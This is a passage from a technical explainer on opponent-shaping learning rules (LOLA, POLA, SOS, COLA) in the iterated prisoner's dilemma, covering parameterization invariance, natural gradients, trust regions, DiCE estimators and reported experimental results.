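Starting from $p = 0.5$, a gradient step with $\alpha g = 1$ gives different policies under the two parameterizations. With $p = \sigma(\theta)$, the slope is 0.25, so the parameter moves from 0 to 0.25 and the probability rises to 0.562. With $p = \sigma(3\theta)$, the slope is 0.75, so the parameter moves from 0 to 0.75, which raises the logit $3\theta$ to 2.25 and the probability to 0.905.

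If this agent is the imagined opponent in an inner step, agent 1's update also depends on how the opponent's response would change if agent 1's policy made $g$ slightly larger. For the two gradient steps, $p$ rises at a rate of 0.06 per unit of $\alpha g$ in the first parameterization and 0.19 in the second, so a LOLA agent would treat the second opponent as about three times as easy to influence. For the proximal step, the rate is 0.15 per unit of $g/\beta$ in both parameterizations.

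### What the theorem assumes

Zhao and colleagues assume that every minimiser is unique and note that this fails if different parameters can produce the same policy. Taken literally, the assumption means the theorem applies to very few cases. In a plain table, each policy has only one list of parameters, so any deterministic update rule, including LOLA, is invariant by their definition. In a network whose hidden units allow the doubling and halving of weights described earlier, a policy that uses those units has infinitely many sets of weights, so the minimising weights are not unique.

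The proof still works if the minimisation runs over policies instead of parameters. Each agent then chooses from the policies its representation can express, and only the minimising policy has to be unique. The theorem then covers two sets of weights in one network. It also covers the change of basis, which the original definition leaves out because it compares parameters under a single map.

For tabular policies in the one-step IPD, large enough values of $\beta_{\text{in}}$ and $\beta_{\text{out}}$ guarantee a unique minimising policy, because the KL divergence is strictly convex in the new probabilities. This guarantee requires that the starting probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1 and that the divergence gives every state some weight. With smaller penalties, the minimum may not be unique. Suppose the one-state agent has the loss $-g(p - 0.5)^2$, which falls as $p$ moves away from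 0.5. With $\beta = g/4$, its objective has two equally good minima, at $p = 0.15$ and $p = 0.85$, and POLA's formulation does not specify which to choose. Zhao and colleagues do not prove that the penalties in their experiments are large enough to rule out such ties.

"Proximal Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" argues that non-uniqueness isn't a problem in practice, because its algorithms approximate each minimisation with several gradient steps. This ensures that the algorithm returns an answer, but if there are several minima, the one it finds can depend on the parameters in which the steps are taken. The solver can therefore reintroduce the dependence that POLA is meant to remove.

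A second condition is that the two representations can express the same policies. The single linear layer from the previous section can express tit-for-tat, but unlike a table, it can't express a policy that tends to cooperate after CC and DD and to defect after DC and CD. A table and a linear layer that start from the same policy may therefore get different POLA updates if the table's best candidate is a policy the layer can't express.

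Requiring the update to be independent of the parameters does not determine which divergence to use. In the one-state example with $g/\beta = 1$, $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|p)$ gives $p = 0.707$, the reversed divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\|p_0)$ gives $p = 0.731$, and the squared difference $(p - p_0)^2$ gives $p = 1$. All three updates are independent of the parameters.

With several states, the weights in the average also matter. For the naive learners from the previous section, which cooperate half the time in every state, the gradient pushes down the logit after each of the four outcomes six times as hard as the opening logit, because each outcome occurs six times as often in discounted terms. A short proximal step therefore moves those four logits six times as far as the opening one if the divergence weights all five states equally, but moves all five equally far if the weights match how often the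 states occur. Zhao and colleagues use equal weights in one practical version of POLA and the states visited in sampled games in another. With the second weighting, a state that never occurs has neither a loss nor a penalty, so its probabilities are undetermined. This is one reason they assume that every state has a non-zero chance of occurring.

### Would a natural gradient do the same?

There is an older method for making gradient steps independent of parameters, which requires no nested optimisation. Amari's natural gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix $F$. Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, applied it to reinforcement learning. For a single state, the entries of the matrix are

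$$F_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial \theta_j}\right],$$

with the average taken over the agent's actions. Kakade then averages these matrices over states, weighted by how often the policy visits them. The link with POLA is that for a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is approximately $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top F \Delta$. If one replaces the loss with its tangent and the KL divergence with this approximation, the proximal problem has the solution $\Delta = -\tfrac{1}{\beta} F^{-1}\nabla L$, which is a natural gradient step.

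To see what happens to $G$, write the Fisher matrix in terms of logits. It is a diagonal matrix $F_z$ with entries $w_s\, p_s(1-p_s)$, where $w_s$ is the weight of state $s$. In parameters it becomes $J^\top F_z J$. If the Jacobian $J$ is invertible, the natural gradient step moves the logits by

$$\Delta z \approx -\alpha\, J\,(J^\top F_z J)^{-1} J^\top\, \nabla_z L = -\alpha\, F_z^{-1}\,\nabla_z L.$$

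$J$ cancels, so $G = JJ^\top$ is replaced by $F_z^{-1}$, which depends only on how the agents behave. A LOLA agent would have to make this correction twice, replacing $G_1$ in its own step and $G_2$ in the step it predicts for the opponent.

Ideal POLA contains a similar matrix. If the divergence does not depend on agent 1's policy, differentiating the opponent's minimisation gives a shaping term in which

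$$\big[\nabla^2_{z^2}\,(L^2 + \beta_{\text{in}} D)\big]^{-1}$$

takes the place of $\eta G_2$, with all derivatives evaluated at the opponent's response. When $\beta_{\text{in}}$ is large, this is close to $F_2^{-1}/\beta_{\text{in}}$, where $F_2$ is the opponent's Fisher matrix in logits. A version of LOLA with natural gradients in both steps is therefore what ideal POLA becomes when the steps are short.

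The difference appears when they are not. The table shows the results of applying the three kinds of update to the one-state example, with $\alpha g = 1$ for the gradient step and $g/\beta = 1$ for the other two. The last column gives the results for an agent that stores the probability itself.

| Update from $p_0 = 0.5$ | $p = \sigma(\theta)$ | $p = \sigma(3\theta)$ | $p = \theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
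| Gradient step | 0.562 | 0.905 | 1.5 (not a probability) |
| Natural gradient step | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.750 |
| Proximal step with KL penalty | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The natural gradient completely removes the effect of rescaling the logit, but not quite all of the effect of switching from logits to probabilities, because the map between those is curved. Martens (2014) proved in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that the natural gradient is exactly invariant if the map between the two sets of parameters is affine (a linear map plus a constant) or if the step size goes to zero. Otherwise, the error depends on the step size and on how strongly the map curves. With steps a tenth as long, the natural gradient and proximal entries in the table all equal 0.525 to three decimals, while the plain gradient still gives 0.506 and 0.556 in the first two columns.

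Song, Song and Ermon (2018) point out in *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* that practitioners often use learning rates near 1, which can lose much of the invariance. They describe an exactly invariant alternative that moves along geodesics, the shortest paths in the space of distributions, but for most models nobody can compute these paths exactly. Their method adds a correction for curvature, which makes the remaining error shrink faster as the steps get shorter.

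This limitation matters more for opponent shaping than for a single learner. An agent can take many short outer steps, but the inner step, which models the opponent's update, must be fairly large before LOLA's push towards reciprocity outweighs the push towards defection. A natural gradient would therefore be least reliable in the inner step, where LOLA most needs the correction.

### When the Fisher matrix has no inverse

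A network with more weights than probabilities always has a singular Fisher matrix, because some changes to the weights leave the policy unchanged. The usual remedy is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which picks the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that solve the problem equally well (*Natural gradient descent with momentum*, 2026). The natural gradient was supposed to avoid using Euclidean length in parameter space, so one might expect the pseudo-inverse to bring back the dependence on parameters.

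To first order, proximal LOLA often doesn't remove the dependence on parameters. Van Oostrum, Müller and Ay proved in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) that if small changes to the weights can move the policy in every direction open to it, the resulting change in policy is the true natural gradient, however many weights there are. Otherwise, the result is the natural gradient projected onto the directions the weights allow. *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) contains a similar result, in which a matrix with eigenvalues of 0 and 1 multiplies the natural gradient step.

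The three-weight network from the previous section, with logits $z_1 = ab$ and $z_2 = ac$, illustrates both cases. The weights $(2, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, 2, 2)$ both give logits of 1 but learn at different speeds under plain gradients. A natural gradient step meant to take the logits to 0 and 2 does so exactly with either set of weights. A step meant to lower both logits to 0 takes them to 0.10 with the first set and 0.03 with the second. This small difference is due to the length of the step.

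The weights $(0, 1, 1)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$ both give logits of 0, so the policies are again identical. But since $a = 0$, only a change in $a$ affects the logits to first order. It moves them together in the first network and in opposite directions in the second. If the gradient pushes both logits down equally, the first network's logits fall and the second's stay at 0. No choice of step size can fix this. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove that no non-trivial rule for choosing a direction from the parameters is independent of parameterization in all such cases.

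Ideal POLA avoids this problem because it compares all the policies the network can express instead of choosing a local direction, and those policies are the same for both sets of weights. This advantage depends on exact minimisation. A solver that used gradients to minimise the proximal objective would start the second network at the same stationary point and get stuck there too, unless noise moved it.

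Numerical safeguards can also make the update depend on the parameters again. The Fisher matrix approaches zero as policies become deterministic, so Kakade added about $10^{-3}$ times the identity matrix at every step of the simulations. In one experiment, on a simple control task, the natural gradient's learning curves still differed when he rescaled the parameters by a factor of 10. He attributed this to the weighting of states, but that explanation is doubtful because the weights depend on the policy and not on the scale of its parameters. The added constant is a more likely cause, because rescaling by 10 multiplies a Fisher entry by 100 but doesn't change the constant. *Covariant Policy Search* (Bagnell and Schneider, 2003) derives a metric from the probabilities of whole paths through a task, which gives an update that transforms correctly when the parameterization changes.

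The constant would matter near tit-for-tat. For a tabular policy with five equally weighted states, the Fisher entry at a cooperation probability of 0.99 is about 0.002, only twice Kakade's constant.

### Trust regions

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits how far the policy can move in one update. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2020) states the problem as maximising an estimate of the learner's improvement over the old policy while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a limit $\delta$. One version of proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017) replaces the limit with a KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues note that their version of POLA for neural networks can be motivated as LOLA with this kind of update in place of the policy gradient step.

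If solved exactly, both problems depend only on policies, so they have the same invariance as a POLA step, but they respond differently to incentives. In the one-state example, a limit of $\delta = 0.094$ gives $p = 0.707$, the same as the penalty with $g/\beta = 1$. If the reward $g$ doubles, the penalised agent moves to 0.809, while the constrained agent stays at 0.707 because it is already at its limit. A shaper changes the opponent's incentives slightly and differentiates the response, and in this example the constrained opponent's derivative is zero. With several states, a constrained opponent could still change the direction of its step, but a penalised one could also change the size.

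TRPO and PPO do not by themselves shape an opponent's learning. Each agent treats the other's policy as fixed, so two such agents are still naive learners, though with more stable updates. Adding a model of the game does not necessarily change this. MATRL (2021) computes a separate TRPO update for each agent and then looks for a Nash equilibrium between the old and new policies. Zhao and colleagues compare it to LookAhead because it finds a best response without steering the opponent's learning.

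*Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020) instead places a KL limit on both players' joint update and uses a bilinear approximation of their interaction. Competitive gradient descent also uses a bilinear approximation, and Willi and colleagues proved that its linearised form coincides with LookAhead and lacks LOLA's shaping term. In their IPD experiments, competitive gradient descent ended in mutual defection. POLA needs both a distance between policies and an outer problem that accounts for how the opponent's solution changes.

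### Why SOS and COLA are not invariant

Two other corrections of LOLA address different faults and still depend on how the policy is parameterized. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) introduces Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) because LOLA can move agents away from points where neither has any reason to change. In the paper's example, two riders facing opposite directions on a tandem both prefer to pedal forwards. Each LOLA agent tries to make the other give way, and both end up worse off.

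SOS blends LOLA with LookAhead. If $\xi_0$ is the LookAhead gradient and $\chi$ the shaping term, its update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(\xi_0 - p\,\alpha\,\chi),$$

where $p$ is a mixing weight, not a probability. It is 0 for LookAhead and 1 for LOLA. Two criteria set it. The first lowers $p$ if the shaping term would turn the update too far against the LookAhead direction, which the algorithm checks with an inner product. The second sets $p$ to at most $\|\xi\|^2$ when the norm of the agents' ordinary gradients, $\|\xi\|$, falls below a threshold $b$.

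Both criteria use Euclidean lengths in parameter space, so SOS depends on the parameterization in one more way than LOLA does. Suppose the gradient with respect to the logits has length 0.05 and $b = 0.1$. The second criterion then limits $p$ to 0.0025, and the agent hardly shapes its opponent. If the program stores the same logits in units of ten, the gradient has length 0.5, which is above the threshold, and the criterion allows full shaping. SOS is still guaranteed to converge locally to stable fixed points. A smooth, invertible change of parameters does not alter those points, but the change can affect which of them the agents reach.

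COLA, the method of Willi and colleagues, deals with an inconsistency. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong when the opponent uses LOLA too. COLA trains two neural networks to produce updates $f_1$ and $f_2$ that are correct about each other:

$$f_1 = -\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1} L^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = -\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^2} L^2(\theta^1 + f_1, \theta^2).$$

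Each equation sets a change in parameters equal to a gradient, the same mismatch as in plain gradient descent. After a linear change of basis, the condition for agent 1's logits becomes $\Delta z^1 = -\alpha\, G_1 \nabla_{z^1} L^1$, and the condition for agent 2 contains $G_2$ in the same way. Two updates that are consistent in one basis are therefore generally inconsistent in another. Training adds to the dependence because it minimises the Euclidean length of the error over parameters drawn from a fixed range, such as −7 to 7 for games with probabilities as actions.

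Consistency did not produce reciprocity either. In the IPD, COLA learned policies with a near-optimal total payoff but did not find tit-for-tat. Unlike COLA, POLA is invariant. It is not consistent, because each POLA agent still models its opponent as naive. Zhao and colleagues leave invariant versions of COLA and SOS to future work.

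## How does outer POLA work, and does it find tit-for-tat?

Ideal POLA requires an agent to solve one minimisation inside another, which Zhao and colleagues describe as usually intractable. Their simplest approximation is outer POLA. Agent 1 still chooses its new policy by proximal minimisation, but it imagines that the opponent takes a single gradient step, as in LOLA:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \arg\min_{\phi} \Big( L^1\big(\pi_{\phi}, \pi_{\tilde\theta^2(\phi)}\big) + \beta_{\text{out}}\, \frac{1}{5}\sum_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta^1}(s)\,\|\,\pi_{\phi}(s)\big) \Big), \qquad \tilde\theta^2(\phi) = \theta^2 - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} L^2(\pi_{\phi}, \pi_{\theta^2})$$

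The sum gives equal weight to each of the five states of the one-step IPD. Zhao and colleagues chose equal weights because they give the closest analogue of squared distance between two tables. The method needs exact losses, and they tested it only in games small enough for a table.

### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm finds the minimum by repeated gradient steps:

1. Copy the agent's parameters: $\phi \leftarrow \theta^1$.
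2. Compute the opponent's step in response to the candidate: $\tilde\theta^2 \leftarrow \theta^2 - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} L^2(\pi_\phi, \pi_{\theta^2})$.
3. Move the candidate down the gradient of the loss plus the penalty, with step size $\alpha_1$: $\phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha_1 \nabla_\phi \big[L^1(\pi_\phi, \pi_{\tilde\theta^2}) + \beta_{\text{out}}\,\tfrac15\sum_s \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^1}(s)\|\pi_\phi(s))\big]$.
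4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\phi$ stops changing, and return $\phi$.

The copy in step 1 is necessary because the loop uses both the old and the new policy. It updates the candidate $\phi$ and keeps $\theta^1$ fixed, so the penalty can measure how far the new policy is from the old one.

Step 2 starts from the opponent's real parameters $\theta^2$ on every pass, so the opponent never takes more than one imagined step, but the policy it responds to changes. Suppose $f = 4/3$, $\gamma = 0.96$ and $\eta = 5$, and the opponent uses a plain table and cooperates half the time in every state. If agent 1's candidate also cooperates half the time, the imagined step lowers the opponent's probability of cooperating to 0.08 after each of the four outcomes. If the candidate is tit-for-tat, the same step raises it to about 0.91. At $f = 1.1$, these probabilities are 0.03 and 0.64, so even tit-for-tat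 can expect much less cooperation in return.

The gradient in step 3 passes through step 2, as it does in LOLA. On the first pass, the candidate equals the old policy, where the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so this pass is exactly a LOLA update with step size $\alpha_1$. Later passes differ from a series of LOLA updates because the opponent's real policy stays fixed and the penalty starts to push the candidate back toward the old policy.

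### How far one update can go

For a plain table, the loop stops when the two forces on each logit balance:

$$\frac{\beta_{\text{out}}}{5}\,\big(p_s - p_s^{\text{old}}\big) = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_s}$$

Here $F$ is agent 1's loss against the updated opponent, and $p_s$ is the probability of cooperating in state $s$. The penalty's pull, on the left, never exceeds $\beta_{\text{out}}/5$. With $\beta_{\text{out}} = 0.1$ and a starting probability of 0.5, it is at most 0.01, while the slope of a naive learner's loss at the same starting point is 0.5 for each logit that follows an outcome. A penalty this weak stops the candidate only where the sigmoid is nearly flat. If the loss kept falling at the same rate per unit of probability, a single update would take a probability from 0.5 to 0.995.

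Outer POLA's updates are large, despite the name "proximal", so very few of them can be enough. The commands that Silent-Zebra published for the experiment run outer POLA for two updates with tabular policies and with neural networks, and for ten in the transformed basis. They run LOLA for 30 updates with tabular policies and 100 with neural networks. These counts do not measure computing time, since each outer POLA update contains a loop of gradient steps. When Lee and colleagues adapted the method for their tournament, they capped this loop at 5,000 steps.

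### What remains of ideal POLA

Outer POLA keeps the proximal outer step but not the proximal inner step. It removes the effect of $G_1$, one of the two matrices in the LOLA update, provided that the loop finds the same minimum in either parameterization. The other matrix, $G_2$, still affects the update because the opponent's imagined step is an ordinary gradient step in its own parameters.

Tuning $\eta$ can only partly make up for this. At $f = 1.33$, the published commands use $\eta = 5$ for plain tables and $\eta = 0.4$ in the transformed basis, where the parameter for one state also shifts the logits of the other four. When both agents start by cooperating half the time, the opponent's imagined step with a plain table lowers its probability of cooperating to 0.08 after every outcome. In the transformed basis, the smaller $\eta$ gives nearly the same probability, 0.09, after DD, DC and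 CC (from the opponent's side), but after CD the probability rises to 0.74. Tuning $\eta$ corrects the scale of the opponent's response but not its direction, so agent 1 still responds to a different imagined opponent than it would with a plain table.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that outer POLA is only approximately invariant. The single-update demonstration described earlier used outer POLA, which kept the policies of two behaviourally identical networks similar. The command for that demonstration sets $\beta_{\text{out}} = 5$, while the training experiment at $f = 1.33$ used 0.13. A stronger penalty holds both networks closer to their shared starting policy, which by itself makes their policies more alike. The updates in training were therefore probably less invariant than the demonstration suggests.

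### The experiment

Both agents in a pair used the same learning rule and the same kind of parameterization, and all of them started close to random play. Zhao and colleagues ran each setting 20 times, with $f$ at 1.1, 1.25, 1.33, 1.4 and 1.6. They counted a run as having found tit-for-tat if it met two conditions:

- The agents' average reward was more than 80% of what full cooperation would earn.
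- Both agents cooperated with probability below 0.65 when the opponent had just defected.

The first condition excludes mutual defection and the second excludes unconditional cooperation. Zhao and colleagues call the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and publish the average policies.

They tuned each combination of rule and parameterization separately and reported the settings with the highest success rate. For LOLA, they raised or lowered the two step sizes until the results stopped improving. For outer POLA, they tuned $\eta$ and $\beta_{\text{out}}$ and spent less effort on $\alpha_1$, which affects only the speed and stability of the loop. These are the published settings at $f = 1.33$:

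| Rule and parameterization | Inner step $\eta$ | Outer step | $\beta_{\text{out}}$ | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table | 3 | 25 | none | 30 |
| LOLA, network | 0.4 | 0.05 | none | 100 |
| Outer POLA, table | 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Outer POLA, network | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Outer POLA, transformed table | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |

The results have no row for LOLA with a transformed table because Silent-Zebra found no settings that worked. Tabular LOLA used the same settings for every value of $f$, while the settings for the others changed with $f$. Outer POLA with networks, for example, used $\eta = 0.3$ at $f = 1.1$ and 0.12 at $f = 1.6$. The comparison therefore shows what each rule can do when tuned for a particular game, and is weaker evidence of how it would do in a new one. Two updates are also too few to show whether the agents would keep their policies if they went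 on learning.

By the criterion above, LOLA with plain tables found tit-for-tat in every run at every $f$ above 1. With networks it never found tit-for-tat at $f = 1.25$ or below, and with transformed tables it failed at every $f$. Outer POLA found tit-for-tat with both plain tables and networks, and it kept most of its success with transformed tables. As checks, Zhao and colleagues showed that naive learners never found tit-for-tat and that every rule led to defection when $f$ was below 1, where mutual cooperation pays less than mutual defection. Lee and colleagues later reproduced these results with an implementation that agreed with the original code to within $10^{-9}$.

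### What the success rates hide

The average policies give a more mixed picture. Each figure is a probability of cooperating, averaged over 20 runs and both agents.

| $f$ | Rule | Parameterization | DD | DC | CD | CC | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | LOLA | Table | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | LOLA | Network | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | LOLA | Transformed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
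| 1.1 | Outer POLA | Table | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1.1 | Outer POLA | Network | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1.1 | Outer POLA | Transformed | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 1.33 | LOLA | Table | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.33 | LOLA | Network | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 1.33 | LOLA | Transformed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.33 | Outer POLA | Table | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
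| 1.33 | Outer POLA | Network | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 1.33 | Outer POLA | Transformed | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

With tabular policies, LOLA works better than outer POLA, because outer POLA only comes close to tit-for-tat. Outer POLA has an advantage only with the other two parameterizations.

Outer POLA's agents are also more forgiving than tit-for-tat. With networks, an agent that cooperated while its opponent defected cooperates again almost half the time, and so does the tabular version at $f = 1.1$. Both rates are well below the 0.65 that the criterion allows. The forgiveness doesn't last, because an agent that has itself defected hardly ever cooperates if the opponent defects again.

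That limit is generous. Suppose an agent always cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability $b$ after its opponent defects. Cooperating lowers the opponent's payoff by $1 - f/2$ now and raises it by $\gamma (1-b) f/2$ in the next round, so it is worthwhile only if $b$ is below about 0.48 at $f = 4/3$, or about 0.15 at $f = 1.1$. An agent with $b = 0.6$ could pass the test even though its opponent would do best by always defecting.

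Whether outer POLA's agents are too forgiving depends on $f$. At $f = 1.33$, the opponent's best reply to the average network policy is to cooperate in every round, which earns a discounted total of 7.8, compared with 1.3 for constant defection. At $f = 1.1$, constant defection also does badly, but the opponent can exploit the agent's forgiveness by defecting whenever it expects the agent to cooperate, then cooperating to restore the agent's cooperation. Against the average tabular policy, this earns about 4.3, compared with 2.5 for steady cooperation. Against exact tit-for-tat, it would not beat steady cooperation. A run at $f = 1.1$ can therefore count as a success without giving the opponent a reason to keep cooperating.

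These calculations treat the average policy as if a single agent played it, but a published average of 0.45 could come from 20 similar runs or from a mix of strict and lenient ones.

The same caution applies to outer POLA's weakest result, the transformed basis at $f = 1.1$. The average agent cooperates with probability 0.87 after mutual cooperation but only 0.29 after DC, so a pair seldom recovers from a defection. Two agents playing this policy would earn about 12% of the return from full cooperation. Some runs may have done much better and others may have ended in defection, but outer POLA was still far less reliable here than with plain tables. Two agents with the average network policy at $f = 1.33$ would earn 83%, just above the threshold. They would lose most of the other 17% because they cooperate on the first move only 68% of the time.

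### Easier dilemmas

LOLA's trouble with networks is largely confined to the harder games. As $f$ rises, the average policy changes from near-constant defection to something like reciprocity:

| LOLA with networks | DD | DC | CD | CC | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = 1.25$ | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| $f = 1.4$ | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| $f = 1.6$ | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

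At $f = 1.6$, outer POLA's networks cooperate with average probabilities of 0.03, 0.95, 0.28, 0.99 and 0.87 in the same states. They are stricter after a defection and more likely to cooperate on the first move, but the difference is much smaller than at $f = 1.1$.

LOLA still does not find tit-for-tat in the transformed basis when the game is easier. At $f = 1.6$, its agents cooperate with probability 0.87 after CD and 0.10 everywhere else. These averages would fit a mixture in which nine in ten agents cooperate only after CD and the rest cooperate everywhere except after CD. One would expect both patterns if the transformation moves four logits together and the fifth the opposite way. Neither is tit-for-tat, since the first punishes cooperation and the second cooperates after mutual defection.

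## How is POLA run with neural networks, and what did it achieve?

Outer POLA needs exact losses, which are unavailable when the policy is a recurrent network that reads the whole history of a game. Zhao and colleagues designed POLA-DiCE for such policies. It estimates the losses and their derivatives from sampled games. They compared it with the corresponding version of LOLA in an IPD with full history and in the coin game.

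### Why a recurrent policy has no exact loss

In the one-step IPD, a matrix with four rows is enough to calculate the loss. If the agents remember the whole game, what they do in round 10 can depend on all nine earlier outcomes. Each round has four possible outcomes, so about 262,000 histories can precede round 10, and about $3 \times 10^{29}$ can precede round 50, the last round in these experiments. An exact loss would have to cover all of them, so the agents instead estimate it by playing a few thousand games and averaging the discounted rewards.

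That average estimates the loss, but a program can't get a useful derivative from it directly. The rewards in a finished game are fixed numbers. A small change in a parameter would not alter them, only the probability of that game occurring. Policy gradient methods get around this with the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big],$$

where $R$ is the return from a sampled game and $p_\theta$ is the probability of the actions in it. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the score of those actions.

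This is enough for a naive learner. An opponent shaper must also differentiate the opponent's step with respect to its own parameters. Agent 2's estimated gradient is a sampled reward multiplied by the score of agent 2's actions. The reward is a fixed number, and the score contains only agent 2's parameters. Differentiating this product with respect to agent 1's parameters in code therefore gives zero, and the shaping term disappears. In the 2017 LOLA paper, Foerster and colleagues used a Taylor expansion and derived the missing second-order term by hand, which limited them to a single imagined step.

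### A sampled loss with correct derivatives

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, solved this problem with a factor whose value is always 1 but whose derivative is not zero. Let $\tau_t$ be the sum of the log-probabilities of all actions by both agents up to round $t$. The factor is

$$\square_t = \exp\big(\tau_t - \bot(\tau_t)\big),$$

where $\bot$ leaves a number's value unchanged but makes the program treat it as a constant when differentiating. The exponent is zero, so $\square_t = 1$. Its derivative is $\square_t \nabla \tau_t$, which still contains $\square_t$, so the program can differentiate it again. Agent 1's sampled loss is

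$$\mathcal{L}^1 = -\sum_t \gamma^t\, \square_t\, r^1_t.$$

Foerster and colleagues prove that differentiating this expression any number of times gives an unbiased estimate of the corresponding derivative of the true loss.

A game with two moves shows what the factor adds. Agent 2 moves first and cooperates with probability $y$. Agent 1 then cooperates with probability $a$ if agent 2 cooperated, and with probability $b$ if it defected. With $f = 4/3$, agent 2's expected reward is $\tfrac23[ya + (1-y)b] - \tfrac13 y$. Its slope in $y$ is $\tfrac23(a-b) - \tfrac13$, so raising $a$ increases agent 2's incentive to cooperate at a rate of $\tfrac23$. This is the mixed derivative that a shaper needs. If all three probabilities are 0.5, the four possible games are equally likely:

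| Agent 2, agent 1 | Agent 2's reward | Score for $y$ | Score for $a$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 4/3 |
| C, D | −1/3 | 2 | −2 | 4/3 |
| D, C | 2/3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| D, D | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The average product is $\tfrac23$, which is the right answer. Without the factor $\square$, the estimate would be zero.

Second derivatives are harder to estimate than first derivatives. In the one-step IPD, Foerster and colleagues compared DiCE's estimates from 100,000 samples with exact values and found a correlation of 0.999 for first derivatives and 0.97 for second derivatives. Noise is a greater problem in long games because the second derivative multiplies each reward by two sums of scores, one for each agent, and by round 50 each sum has 50 terms.

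To reduce the noise, Zhao and colleagues use the version that Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster introduced in *Loaded DiCE* (2019):

$$\mathcal{L}^1 = -\sum_t \gamma^t\,(\square_t - \square_{t-1})\,A^1_t$$

The advantage $A^1_t$ measures how much better agent 1 did from round $t$ onward than a critic predicted. The critic is a separate network that estimates the return from a given state. The original DiCE needed sampled rewards and could not use a critic's estimates in their place.

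The difference $\square_t - \square_{t-1}$ is always zero, so this expression no longer estimates the loss, but its derivatives are still useful. The first derivative contains only the scores of the actions in round $t$. The mixed second derivative pairs each agent's action in round $t$ with the other agent's actions up to that round. These pairs include agent 2's earlier cooperation with agent 1's present reply, which reciprocity depends on.

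In these experiments, the advantage uses all sampled rewards up to the end of the game and the critic's prediction for what would follow. This keeps the bias from an inaccurate critic low but leaves more noise than relying on the critic earlier would. The critic still matters near the end of a game because, with $\gamma = 0.96$, rewards beyond round 50 carry 66% of the total weight when ten rounds remain, up from 13% in the first round.

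### POLA-DiCE step by step

POLA-DiCE replaces each of ideal POLA's two minimisations with a fixed number of gradient steps, $M$ for the outer problem and $K$ for the inner one. Agent 1's update works like this:

1. Copy agent 1's parameters: $\phi^1 \leftarrow \theta^1$.
2. Start the imagined opponent from the real one: $\phi^2 \leftarrow \theta^2$.
3. Play a batch of games between $\phi^1$ and $\phi^2$, and use them for one inner step: $\phi^2 \leftarrow \phi^2 - \alpha_2 \nabla_{\phi^2}\big[\mathcal{L}^2 + \beta_{\text{in}}\bar D(\theta^2\|\phi^2)\big]$.
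4. Repeat step 3, with new games each time, until the opponent has taken $K$ steps.
5. Play another batch between $\phi^1$ and the updated $\phi^2$, and use it for one outer step: $\phi^1 \leftarrow \phi^1 - \alpha_1 \nabla_{\phi^1}\big[\mathcal{L}^1 + \beta_{\text{out}}\bar D(\theta^1\|\phi^1)\big]$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until agent 1 has taken $M$ outer steps, and return $\phi^1$.

The gradient in step 5 passes through all $K$ inner steps, which is why the inner losses need DiCE. Agent 2 updates the same way with the roles reversed. All these games are played in a simulator, so the agents need to know the rules of the environment. In the basic version they also read each other's parameters, while in POLA-OM they use a model of the opponent instead.

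The penalty $\bar D$ is the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the states that came up in the sampled games:

$$\bar D(\theta\|\phi) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(s)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(s)\big)$$

In the full-history IPD, each state is the whole history of the game so far, and a batch of 2,000 games with 50 rounds each contains 100,000 states, including repeats. Outer POLA weights all states equally, which would be impractical for all possible histories, most of which almost never occur.

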